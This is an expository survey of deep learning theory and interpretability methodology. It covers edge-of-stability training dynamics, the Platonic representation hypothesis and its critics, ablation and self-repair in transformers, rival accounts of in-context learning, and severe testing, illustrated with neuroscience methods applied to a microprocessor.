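They then changed the threshold. In one run they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and sharpness immediately began climbing again until it reached the new threshold of 300. In other runs they added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The quadratic calculation gives a threshold of (2 + 2β)/η for Polyak's version of momentum and (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)) for Nesterov's, where β sets how much carries over. If β is 0.9 and η is 0.01, these thresholds are 380 and about 136, compared with 200 without momentum. At each setting they tried, sharpness rose to the calculated value and levelled off.

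A vaguer theory, such as that large steps favour flatter regions, would predict the right direction but not these numbers. The numbers follow from the training settings alone, so no one could have tuned them to fit. The pattern also held in eleven small architectures, a transformer trained on text and several standard image networks. Training one of those image networks without crossing the threshold would take at least 16,622 steps, but training it with a step size of 0.16 took 329. Cohen and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues had already found in 2018 that sharpness was close to 2/η at the end of full-batch training. They credit Jastrzębski and colleagues, who worked with small batches, with conjecturing the general behaviour in 2020.

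Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why training survives at the edge. They build on earlier work by Damian and colleagues that uses a more accurate approximation of the loss. Suppose the swinging weights are a distance x from their average position w̄, along the sharpest direction u. Writing S for the sharpness, the slope at that point is approximately

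$$\nabla L(\bar{w} + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar{w}) + x\,S(\bar{w})\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S(\bar{w})$$

The term in x produces the swings. The term in x², which a quadratic approximation leaves out, points in the direction that increases sharpness fastest. Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, so the swings reduce sharpness, and wider swings reduce it more. When sharpness rises above 2/η, the swings grow until they bring it back below that value, and then they shrink.

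To get the long-run path, they averaged over the swings. The term in x cancels out because the weights swing both ways, but the term in x² does not. The smoothed path, which they call the central flow, is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla S(w)\right], \qquad \sigma^2(t) = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S(w), -\nabla L(w)\rangle}{\lVert \nabla S(w)\rVert^2}$$

Here σ² is the average of x², and its formula is the only choice that holds sharpness at exactly 2/η. The levelling-off at 2/η is therefore built into the equation and isn't evidence for it. But the equation also predicts the size of the swings and the path of the weights over long stretches of training. Neither was fitted, and both closely matched measurements. By contrast, gradient flow, the usual smooth approximation to gradient descent, drifts far from the real path once sharpness reaches 2/η.

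The theory is derived informally, covers only full-batch training, and does not explain why sharpness rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate allows it to increase.

People nearly always train on small batches, and sharpness then need not settle at any fixed value. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore used a broader definition of the edge to study language models of up to 787 million weights. At points during training, they replaced the true loss with its quadratic approximation, corrected for directions that curve downwards, and simulated training at several step sizes. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real step size but diverged at 1.2 times, so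 the real run was close to the threshold. Most of their runs were close to it too, but not once the step size had become small enough or when the batches were too small. So the exact 2/η rule applies to full-batch training, while a looser version holds in much of ordinary practice.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Hypotheses about what networks represent rarely make predictions that exact. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and better models supposedly recover more of the world that produced them.

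Huh and colleagues offered three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also proved a result about an idealised world in which every picture or sentence preserves all the information about the event behind it. In that world, certain networks that learn which observations occur together end up measuring the similarity of two items, apart from a constant, as

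$$K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This is the pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. It is the same whether the network learns from pictures or text.

An image model and a language model have different activations, so nobody can compare them number by number. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead:

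1. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. They ran the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model.
3. For each image and its caption, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model's space and the ten nearest captions in the language model's space.
4. They counted how many of the ten matched, divided by ten, and averaged over the whole set.

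Identical neighbourhoods would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.01. Better language models scored higher with vision models, as the hypothesis predicts, but the scores only reached 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much left to explain. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations.

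*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates several claims that people tend to treat as one. Different models may share some structure, and the amount they share may be growing. A further claim is that the shared structure describes the world accurately, and a still bolder one is that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. Neighbour scores are directly relevant to whether models share structure and whether they share more over time. They support the claims about reality only if such scores would be unlikely under the rival explanations.

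The most obvious rival explanation is shared data. Image and text models both learn from photos and writing that people with similar interests put on the internet. Both could learn that cats are more closely related to kittens than to bridges without converging on a full model of the world.

Shared design could also explain why models resemble each other. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two models arrange a set of inputs. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so on this measure training made the models less alike. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also used CKA and found that three models of one design were more like each other than like a fourth of a different design, although neighbour overlap did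 not show this difference. Both papers compared only language models, so their results don't explain why a language model would arrange inputs like an image model.

The similarity measures may also be biased. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that even unrelated random activations get a CKA score above zero, and that the score grows with the width of the layers. Large models tend to have wider layers and more of them. Researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so having more layers makes a high score by chance more likely. Both effects make large models look more alike, which is the trend the hypothesis predicts.

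To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, recomputed the best score each time and set a new zero point that only about 5% of chance scores would exceed. If that point is 0.3, a raw score of 0.44 becomes (0.44 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

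Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found a problem with the neighbour scores too. In a set of 1,024 images, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because the set contains only one other vehicle. With millions of images, its nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score between vision and language models held steady when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. So vision and language models share broad categories, which Koepke and colleagues say is expected from overlapping internet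 data, but they arrange the details differently.

Defenders can reply that captions leave out much of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues suggested this too, and more detailed captions raised the scores in their test. In 2025 Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that alignment depends partly on how much information the two kinds of input share. But Koepke and colleagues found that the gains stopped once captions reached between 100 and 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models or two language models.

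Koepke and colleagues also tested the hypothesis's forecast that language models released since 2024 would continue the upward trend. When they measured ability with four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' scores worse than guessing the average of those scores for every model would have. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. The researchers held the vision model fixed in these comparisons, so better vision models might still restore the trend.

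The re-tests also disagree with one another. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports agreement beyond local neighbourhoods, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) traced much of the dispute to the choice of measure. About 88% of the tree links that two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree added little to the neighbour scores. In a larger collection, an input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, which explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. The correction by Gröger and colleagues can remove the CKA trend because of how it handles the best-matching layers. When Shi and colleagues used fixed layers and the original data preparation, the trend kept its direction. They consider global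 convergence an open question.

There is good evidence, then, that capable image and language models agree on broad categories. Shared data would make that agreement nearly as likely as convergence on reality would, so the agreement is more like the observation that raised belief to 11% than the one that raised it to 50%.

The theorem implies a sharper prediction, that similarity should equal pointwise mutual information, which researchers can estimate from data. Huh and colleagues tested this for colours and found that co-occurrence in images gave roughly the same layout as language models and human perception. Extending the test to thousands of concepts would help distinguish the hypothesis from explanations based on shared design or biased measures, but not from one based on shared data. To test that explanation, researchers could train a vision model on pictures from automatic cameras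 and a language model on books older than photography. If the two still agreed more closely as they got larger, shared data would be a poor explanation.

### Learning mechanics and its critics

The edge of stability is among the evidence that Simon and colleagues, who include Jeremy Cohen, gave in April 2026 for their claim that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They call it "learning mechanics" and model it on physics. It would describe training through aggregate quantities, much as statistical mechanics describes a gas without following every particle. Their evidence comes from exactly solvable cases, limits such as infinitely wide networks, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings, and behaviour that recurs across many systems. They want the theory to be:

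- fundamental, so that it starts from the definition of training and eventually explains its own assumptions;
- mathematical, with unambiguous quantitative statements;
- predictive, with simple and repeatable measurements to support its claims;
- comprehensive, covering training, representations and final weights in one picture;
- intuitive, so that it makes deep learning less mysterious;
- useful, for instance in reducing trial and error and giving safety work a firmer basis;
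- humble, meaning explicit about where it stops applying.

Critics reply that work of this kind has mostly derived effects that people already knew about, and has had little influence on how engineers build large language models. They allow one notable exception, methods for transferring training settings from small models to large ones, but say that experiments or toy models can also yield these methods. They add that the theory would not reveal which algorithms a particular network has learned.

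The complaint about retrodiction is partly fair. A retrodiction can meet the "predictive" requirement, which is only that measurements support the claim. Nothing on the list requires a prediction to come before the measurement, or rivals to predict something else. Central flows do better than the complaint implies, because they gave the size of the swings without being fitted to it. But the rise in sharpness that takes networks to the edge of stability still has no accepted explanation.

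Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws as an open problem. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or compute, and researchers normally find the formula's exponents by fitting curves to finished training runs. A theory that gave the exponent for a new dataset before anyone had trained on it would make the kind of prediction the critics say is missing.

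## How should a hypothesis be checked against existing ablations?

Most new predictions take months to test, but anyone can start checking a new hypothesis against published ablations in an afternoon. A match is only a retrodiction, since the results already existed, but a mismatch can be strong evidence against the hypothesis. How strong depends on the kind of ablation and on how the rest of the model responded to it.

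### Kinds of ablation

Most published ablations remove part of a trained model while it runs. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a running total of activations called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. To ablate a head, researchers replace what it adds to the stream, often with zeros or with the head's average output (mean ablation). Mean ablation removes only what varies with the input, so a head that adds the same useful output on every text will look unimportant. Resample ablation instead substitutes the head's output on a different text. The substitute is an output the head really produces, but it carries information about the wrong text, so researchers have to average the results over many substitutes.

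All three show what a trained model relies on for the tested inputs, but not what it needed in order to learn. To find that out, researchers change the architecture, data or training procedure and train again. If a network trained without a component learns to do the same job another way, the component is dispensable, but ordinary networks may still use it.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) combines the two approaches in models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights trained under four curricula. For each model, it compares zeroing the most induction-like 2% of heads in every layer with zeroing the same number of random heads. The random heads are an essential control because removing any heads can do some damage.

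### Self-repair

A head may play a significant role even if removing it leaves performance almost unchanged, because later parts of the model may compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in *The Hydra Effect* by comparing two quantities. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. A layer's direct effect is how much it adds to a token's logit by itself, which one can calculate because the residual stream is a sum. Its total effect is the change in the logit after ablating the layer and letting all the later layers respond. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer can also disrupt the later ones.

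McGrath and colleagues tested a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The total effect of an ablation was often smaller than the direct effect. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had trained without dropout, a method that disables units at random and that had been suggested as the reason models learn to self-repair.

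In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

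Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S, proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21, even though every later component's output is unchanged. As a rough guide, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They recommend either holding S fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which can change the size of the stream the most.

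Self-repair also occurs when a later component normally cancels part of the head's output. If a head adds x and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the pair contributes 0.3x, so removing the head loses only 0.3x. On one task for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of the self-repair to two heads whose normal contribution is negative.

This kind of cancelling also happens in ordinary use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The later layer scales its correction to the strength of what it is correcting, so ablating the earlier layer also removes some of the correction. This can't fully explain self-repair, since GPT-2 lacks the pattern and still repairs itself.

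If ablating a component causes a large drop, that is decent evidence that the model uses it, as long as ablating random components does less damage. A small drop is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the component, unless someone has checked whether later components compensated. This self-repair may be less of a concern for induction heads, which Rushing and Nanda noticed, anecdotally, don't seem to be subject to it.

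### Six principles for reading an intervention

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out six principles for getting from an observation to a claim about mechanism. Many of its examples come from neuroscience, where researchers have faced the same difficulties for longer.

- Measurement shapes the result. Induction heads look important or unimportant in large models depending on how one measures in-context learning.
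- The unit of explanation is itself a hypothesis. Someone who ablates only heads has assumed that heads are the right parts to study. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in eight small models, zeroing the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head did comparable or greater damage to copying than zeroing the head. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and 1.41 without the head.
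- Represented is not the same as used. A probe can often read information from activations that play no part in the model's answer. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise it. The remedy is to change the information and see whether the behaviour follows.
- Causal relevance is not causal role. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, yet a bird with permanent damage there recovers. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits downstream. A researcher should therefore state what operation a component performs, and predict which internal quantities an intervention will change and which it will leave alone.
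- Roles are not yet organisation. While a mouse waits to make a movement, matching areas in both halves of its brain hold the plan. When researchers silenced one side for a moment, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover in time. Either side could keep the plan and restore the other, which no test on a single side would have revealed.
- Look for what stays constant. Across training and model sizes, the parts that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays much the same. The explanation may then belong at the level of the algorithm, and the researcher should go back and reconsider the unit of explanation.

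Hu and colleagues don't expect every study to cover all six principles. The principles are most useful for finding gaps in the evidence for a grand hypothesis, and these gaps are quite different for each explanation of in-context learning.

### Induction heads

At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys of earlier positions and sums their values, giving more weight to better matches. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the earlier head of the induction circuit has marked "sat" as preceded by "cat". The induction head's query at the second "cat" matches the key at positions marked this way, so the head attends to "sat" and raises its logit.

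The matching depends on what the earlier head has written, so an ordinary transformer needs two layers to do this. That gives a prediction about architecture, and Olsson and colleagues tested it. Their one-layer models never acquired much in-context learning. They then let each key mix in the key from the previous position, which makes the earlier head unnecessary:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

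Training sets α, which controls the mixture, and σ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training than they did without the change.

In ordinary models with two or more layers, induction heads and in-context learning appeared during the same short stretch of training. The advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that something else might have formed at the same time, such as a general ability to combine the work of several layers. This is how they rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

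| Evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and the ability appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| A change of architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads removes the ability | Strong | Medium | Not tested |

The strongest test was missing for the broadest part of the claim. Barez and colleagues still describe the full circuit only for a two-layer model, and they note that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

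### Gradient descent in the forward pass

Another proposal is that a transformer's layers carry out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that one layer of linear attention can exactly reproduce one step of gradient descent. Linear attention uses raw match scores, whereas ordinary attention first applies a function called softmax to turn them into positive weights that add up to 1.

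Take a prompt with two examples of the rule y = 2x, namely (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3. A learner that predicts wx has the loss

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(w-2)^2 + (2w-4)^2\right]$$

At w = 0 the slope is −5. With a step size of 0.2, one step of gradient descent moves w to 1, so the learner predicts 3. The slope is then −2.5, and another step moves w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, closer to the right answer of 6.

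Now give a linear attention layer three tokens, each holding a pair (x, y), with 0 as the unknown y of the last one. Let the keys and queries be the x's, let the values be −0.1 times the y's, and let every token attend only to the two examples. The layer then computes

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - 0.1\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_j)$$

| Token | x | y at the start | y after one layer | y after two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
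| First example | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second example | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Query | 3 | 0 | −3 | −4.5 |

With its sign flipped, the query's y is the prediction of gradient descent after one step and after two. The y's of the examples shrink because each layer leaves behind only the error that remains. The match doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Starting from zero weights, one step on N examples with step size η predicts

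$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

for a new input x, and a linear attention layer can always compute this sum.

A layer can do this, but training might not produce one that does. To find out, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples. The trained layer performed as well as one step of gradient descent and made nearly the same predictions, including on inputs of a different scale from those in training. A layer with weights partway between the trained and the constructed ones did equally well. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent because they also corrected for the curvature of the loss.

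This is strong evidence about small models trained on regression. Von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis was far broader, covering transformers trained to predict sequences in general, though they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that the argument relies on regression tasks and on tokens that already contain both an input and its label, and that real models use softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues had partly addressed the point about tokens by finding that trained transformers can use an early layer to bring inputs and labels together. The 2023 paper extends the correspondence to softmax attention by pairing each layer with a second, "dual" model that learns by gradient descent.

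Such correspondences can hold trivially. In linear attention, any weighted sum of values can be rewritten as an update to a linear model. "Attention performs gradient descent" is then true of every linear attention layer, even an untrained one, and no ablation could refute it. The hypothesis becomes testable only once it specifies which loss the layers reduce.

Tests on real language models have been discouraging. The constructed layer ignores the order of the examples, because the sum above is the same in any order. Yet *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that reordering the examples alone could move a model's accuracy from near the best known results to near chance. *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared giving a language model examples in its prompt with training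 it on the same examples. The two methods differed in how they responded to order and how they changed the model's output probabilities. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026), which von Oswald co-authored, now associates computation resembling gradient descent with restricted regression settings.

### Bayesian inference over tasks

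On the Bayesian account, a model has met many tasks in training, and it uses the examples in a prompt to work out which one it faces. Writing D for the examples and t for a possible task, its prediction should be

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_t P(y \mid x, t)\,P(t \mid D)$$

The formula weights each task's answer by the task's probability given the examples. By itself, it implies nothing about heads or layers.

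Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, tested the idea by ablating training data. They generated artificial documents, each governed by a hidden "concept" that a model had to infer to predict the text well. Small transformers trained on these documents acquired in-context learning, but not when all the documents shared one concept or when the transitions between tokens were random. The results fit the account well, but the artificial data were designed to satisfy its assumptions.

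*Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (Raventós et al., 2023) varied the number of regression tasks in the training data. With few tasks, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian whose prior contained only those tasks. Beyond a certain number, it began to solve tasks that were not in the training data, as if its prior covered every possible task. A Bayesian with only the training tasks in its prior would not have done that. We can keep the Bayesian account by assuming a broader prior, but then we have to explain where that prior comes from, since it no longer comes from the training data.

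Real language models can be tested for Bayesian behavior without knowing the prior. Suppose a Bayesian forecaster thinks a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads next time. If the forecaster imagines that toss many times, updates separately on each imagined result and forecasts the toss after it, those forecasts must average 70%, because imagining data adds no information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found that language models violate this requirement, and that their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning implies. The effects of reordering are also a problem for the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian who regards the examples as independent would ignore their order.

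### What wrong labels reveal

One of the most useful ways to compare these accounts is to change the prompt and leave the model intact. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in the prompt's examples with random ones, so a delighted film review might be labelled "negative". Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, accuracy typically fell by no more than about five percentage points. The examples still helped because they showed the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect.

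A mechanism that copies the label of the most similar example should do little better than chance here, and so should gradient descent from zero weights. The Bayesian account fits this ablation better. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning rather than the reverse, and assumes that 10% of labels are wrong. Each ordinary label then multiplies the odds by 9, and each reversed label divides them by 9. The odds stay at 99 to 1 if half of sixteen labels are reversed, but if every label is reversed, three examples are enough to make the reversed meaning about seven times as likely as the usual one.

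Later work showed that labels matter more than Min and colleagues' averages suggested. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that the effect of correct labels varied considerably with the task and setup. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) systematically reversed the labels in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. Large models followed the reversed labels, and their accuracy on the true ones fell below chance, while small models mostly kept to the usual meanings. The odds calculation can fit both results if small models have stronger priors or allow for more errors. But nobody has measured those quantities independently, so they can be adjusted to fit the results after the fact, which makes the fit weak support for the calculation.

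Min and colleagues also chose tasks that a model could largely do already. The results are different when the labels are the only clue to the task. Researchers who study function vectors depend on this difference, because they find the relevant heads by shuffling the answers in a prompt and looking for activity that restores the right answer.

### Induction heads against function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in their 12 models as both an induction head and a function-vector head. For induction, they repeated a random string of 50 tokens and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that induction would copy. For function vectors, they averaged each head's output over correct prompts for a task, inserted this average while the model read a prompt with shuffled answers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. In seven of the models,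 the top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors did not overlap. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

This correlation had misled earlier researchers. When they removed the strongest induction heads, they also removed some function-vector heads, and accuracy on tasks taught by example fell. Yin and Steinhardt saw the same drop until they left the top function-vector heads in place. Model size also mattered, since removing either kind of head had a similar effect in their smallest model.

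Ablating a trained model doesn't show whether induction heads were needed earlier in training. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Induction may therefore help function-vector heads form. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, but then it is hard to explain why removing those with low induction scores still did substantial damage. The natural test, which Yin and Steinhardt left to future work, is to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

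Ablating a group of heads can hide their individual effects if those effects cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small models pairs of digits labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as whether the sum exceeded 7. Among the candidate function-vector heads, "writers" supported the correct label and "cancellers" opposed it. In one setting, removing the writers lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Removing both made almost no difference, so someone who ablated only the whole group would have concluded that these heads did nothing. Removing only the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings. A group that opposed the correct label in one rule task supported correct answers when the task was to give antonyms, so a head's role depends on the task.

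Kapl and colleagues repeated Yin and Steinhardt's comparison in three models of about 3 billion weights or fewer: an ordinary transformer, one that had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one that ran a block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads did more harm to tasks taught by example, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the improvement from early to late tokens. The grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary one. In those two, the harm from removing induction heads rose along the text until it exceeded the harm from removing function-vector heads. How much each mechanism matters therefore depends partly on how the model is built.

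### Which versions survive, and a habit worth having

Each explanation survives in a narrower form than its boldest one:

- Induction heads copy repeated patterns, and they help models use long contexts. They probably aren't the main mechanism by which large models learn a task from a few examples, though they may help to create it.
- Gradient descent is a good description of small linear-attention models trained on regression. As an account of language models it has little support.
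- Exact Bayesian inference fails in real language models. The looser idea that examples mostly help a model recognise a familiar task fits Min and colleagues' results, but not the cases where models learn something new from the labels.
- Function-vector heads have the best causal evidence for tasks taught by example. Calling them "the mechanism" hides the fact that some of them work against the right answer.

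All these hypotheses would have been easier to assess if their supporters had kept a table of published interventions and written down what their idea implied for each. Here is a short one for the bold versions:

| Intervention | Induction heads do most of the work | Gradient descent from zero weights | Bayesian inference over tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise the labels | Near chance | Near chance | Small drop on familiar tasks | Small drop on familiar tasks |
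| Reverse all the labels | Answers reverse | Answers reverse | Answers reverse after enough examples | Large models reverse, small ones mostly don't |
| Reorder the examples | No clear prediction | No change | No change | Sometimes a very large change |
| Remove induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | Large drop | No clear prediction | No prediction | Similar to removing random heads, above a billion weights |

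The entries with no prediction matter as much as the failures. The Bayesian account makes no prediction about removing any particular head, so such experiments can't count for or against it. Someone with a new explanation should add a column for it and fill it in without looking at the results. Asking a colleague who hasn't read the papers to derive the entries from the hypothesis alone is even better. If the colleague can't, the hypothesis isn't yet specific enough to test. If the two sets of entries disagree, the hypothesis's author has probably been relying on an unstated assumption.

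## Could the method have shown the hypothesis to be wrong?

An entry in such a table is weak evidence if the experiment behind it would have had the same result whatever the network was doing. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) says that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the test had a high probability of producing worse agreement if the hypothesis were false. A test that meets the second condition is severe.

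In Mayo's example, someone measures the temperature of a body of water 100 times. The readings scatter by about 10 degrees, so their average, which comes out at 152, is accurate to about 1 degree. If the true temperature were 150, an average this high would occur only about 2% of the time, so the claim that the water is above 150 has passed a severe test. If the true temperature were 153, an average at least this high would occur 84% of the time, so this result is poor evidence that the water is above 153. Data that severely test a modest claim may therefore hardly test a bolder one. For instance, the ablations by Olsson and colleagues were a good test of what induction heads do in small attention-only models, but a very weak test of what they do in large models.

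How severely a hypothesis has been tested also differs from how well it fits the data. Astronomers who tested general relativity first asked whether starlight bent by more than 0.87 arcseconds, half of Einstein's figure, and then whether the sun's gravity was responsible. According to Mayo, many of the explanations that would have saved Newton's theory fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did, and astronomers had to rule them out one by one.

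Mayo therefore distrusts likelihood ratios that compare only two hypotheses. Seeing one white swan gives an infinite likelihood ratio for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it barely tests the 90% claim. Some Bayesians reply that once the data are in, how the test was run doesn't affect what they show. A practical way to satisfy both sides when studying neural networks is to include, among the rival hypotheses, the possibility that the method gives this result on any network. If the method is likely to do so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the test wasn't severe.

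### Neuroscience methods on a known machine

Neuroscientists can rarely find out how often their methods mislead them, because nobody knows the right answer for a brain. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined researchers studying computers instead. One of them gathers a hundred machines already damaged by hammer blows and picks out the few with a specific fault in their video output. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out this kind of experiment on the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers and games consoles that engineers understand at every level. The Visual6502 group had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how all of its roughly 3,500 transistors were connected. Their simulation of the chip could start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and Jonas and Kording treated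 the three games as the behaviours of a laboratory animal.

They began with lesions, the neuroscientist's version of ablation. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the processor could still draw each game's first frame. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 none of the games started. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The chip's transistors make up adders, registers and other general-purpose circuits, not parts for particular games, so it would be a mistake to call any of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". One game may have needed a circuit that the others did not use while starting up.

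Jonas and Kording next tried tuning curves, which show how a cell's activity varies with some property of what the animal sees. They counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and compared the rate of switching with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with the smooth single peak that neuroscientists often find in cells. But none of the five transistors they displayed had any direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

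Correlations were no more helpful. A model that treated 64 transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how the whole group behaved, even though most pairs were nearly uncorrelated. Neuroscientists see the same combination in brains and often take it as a clue to how neurons interact. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that looked like brain waves and were by-products of the computation.

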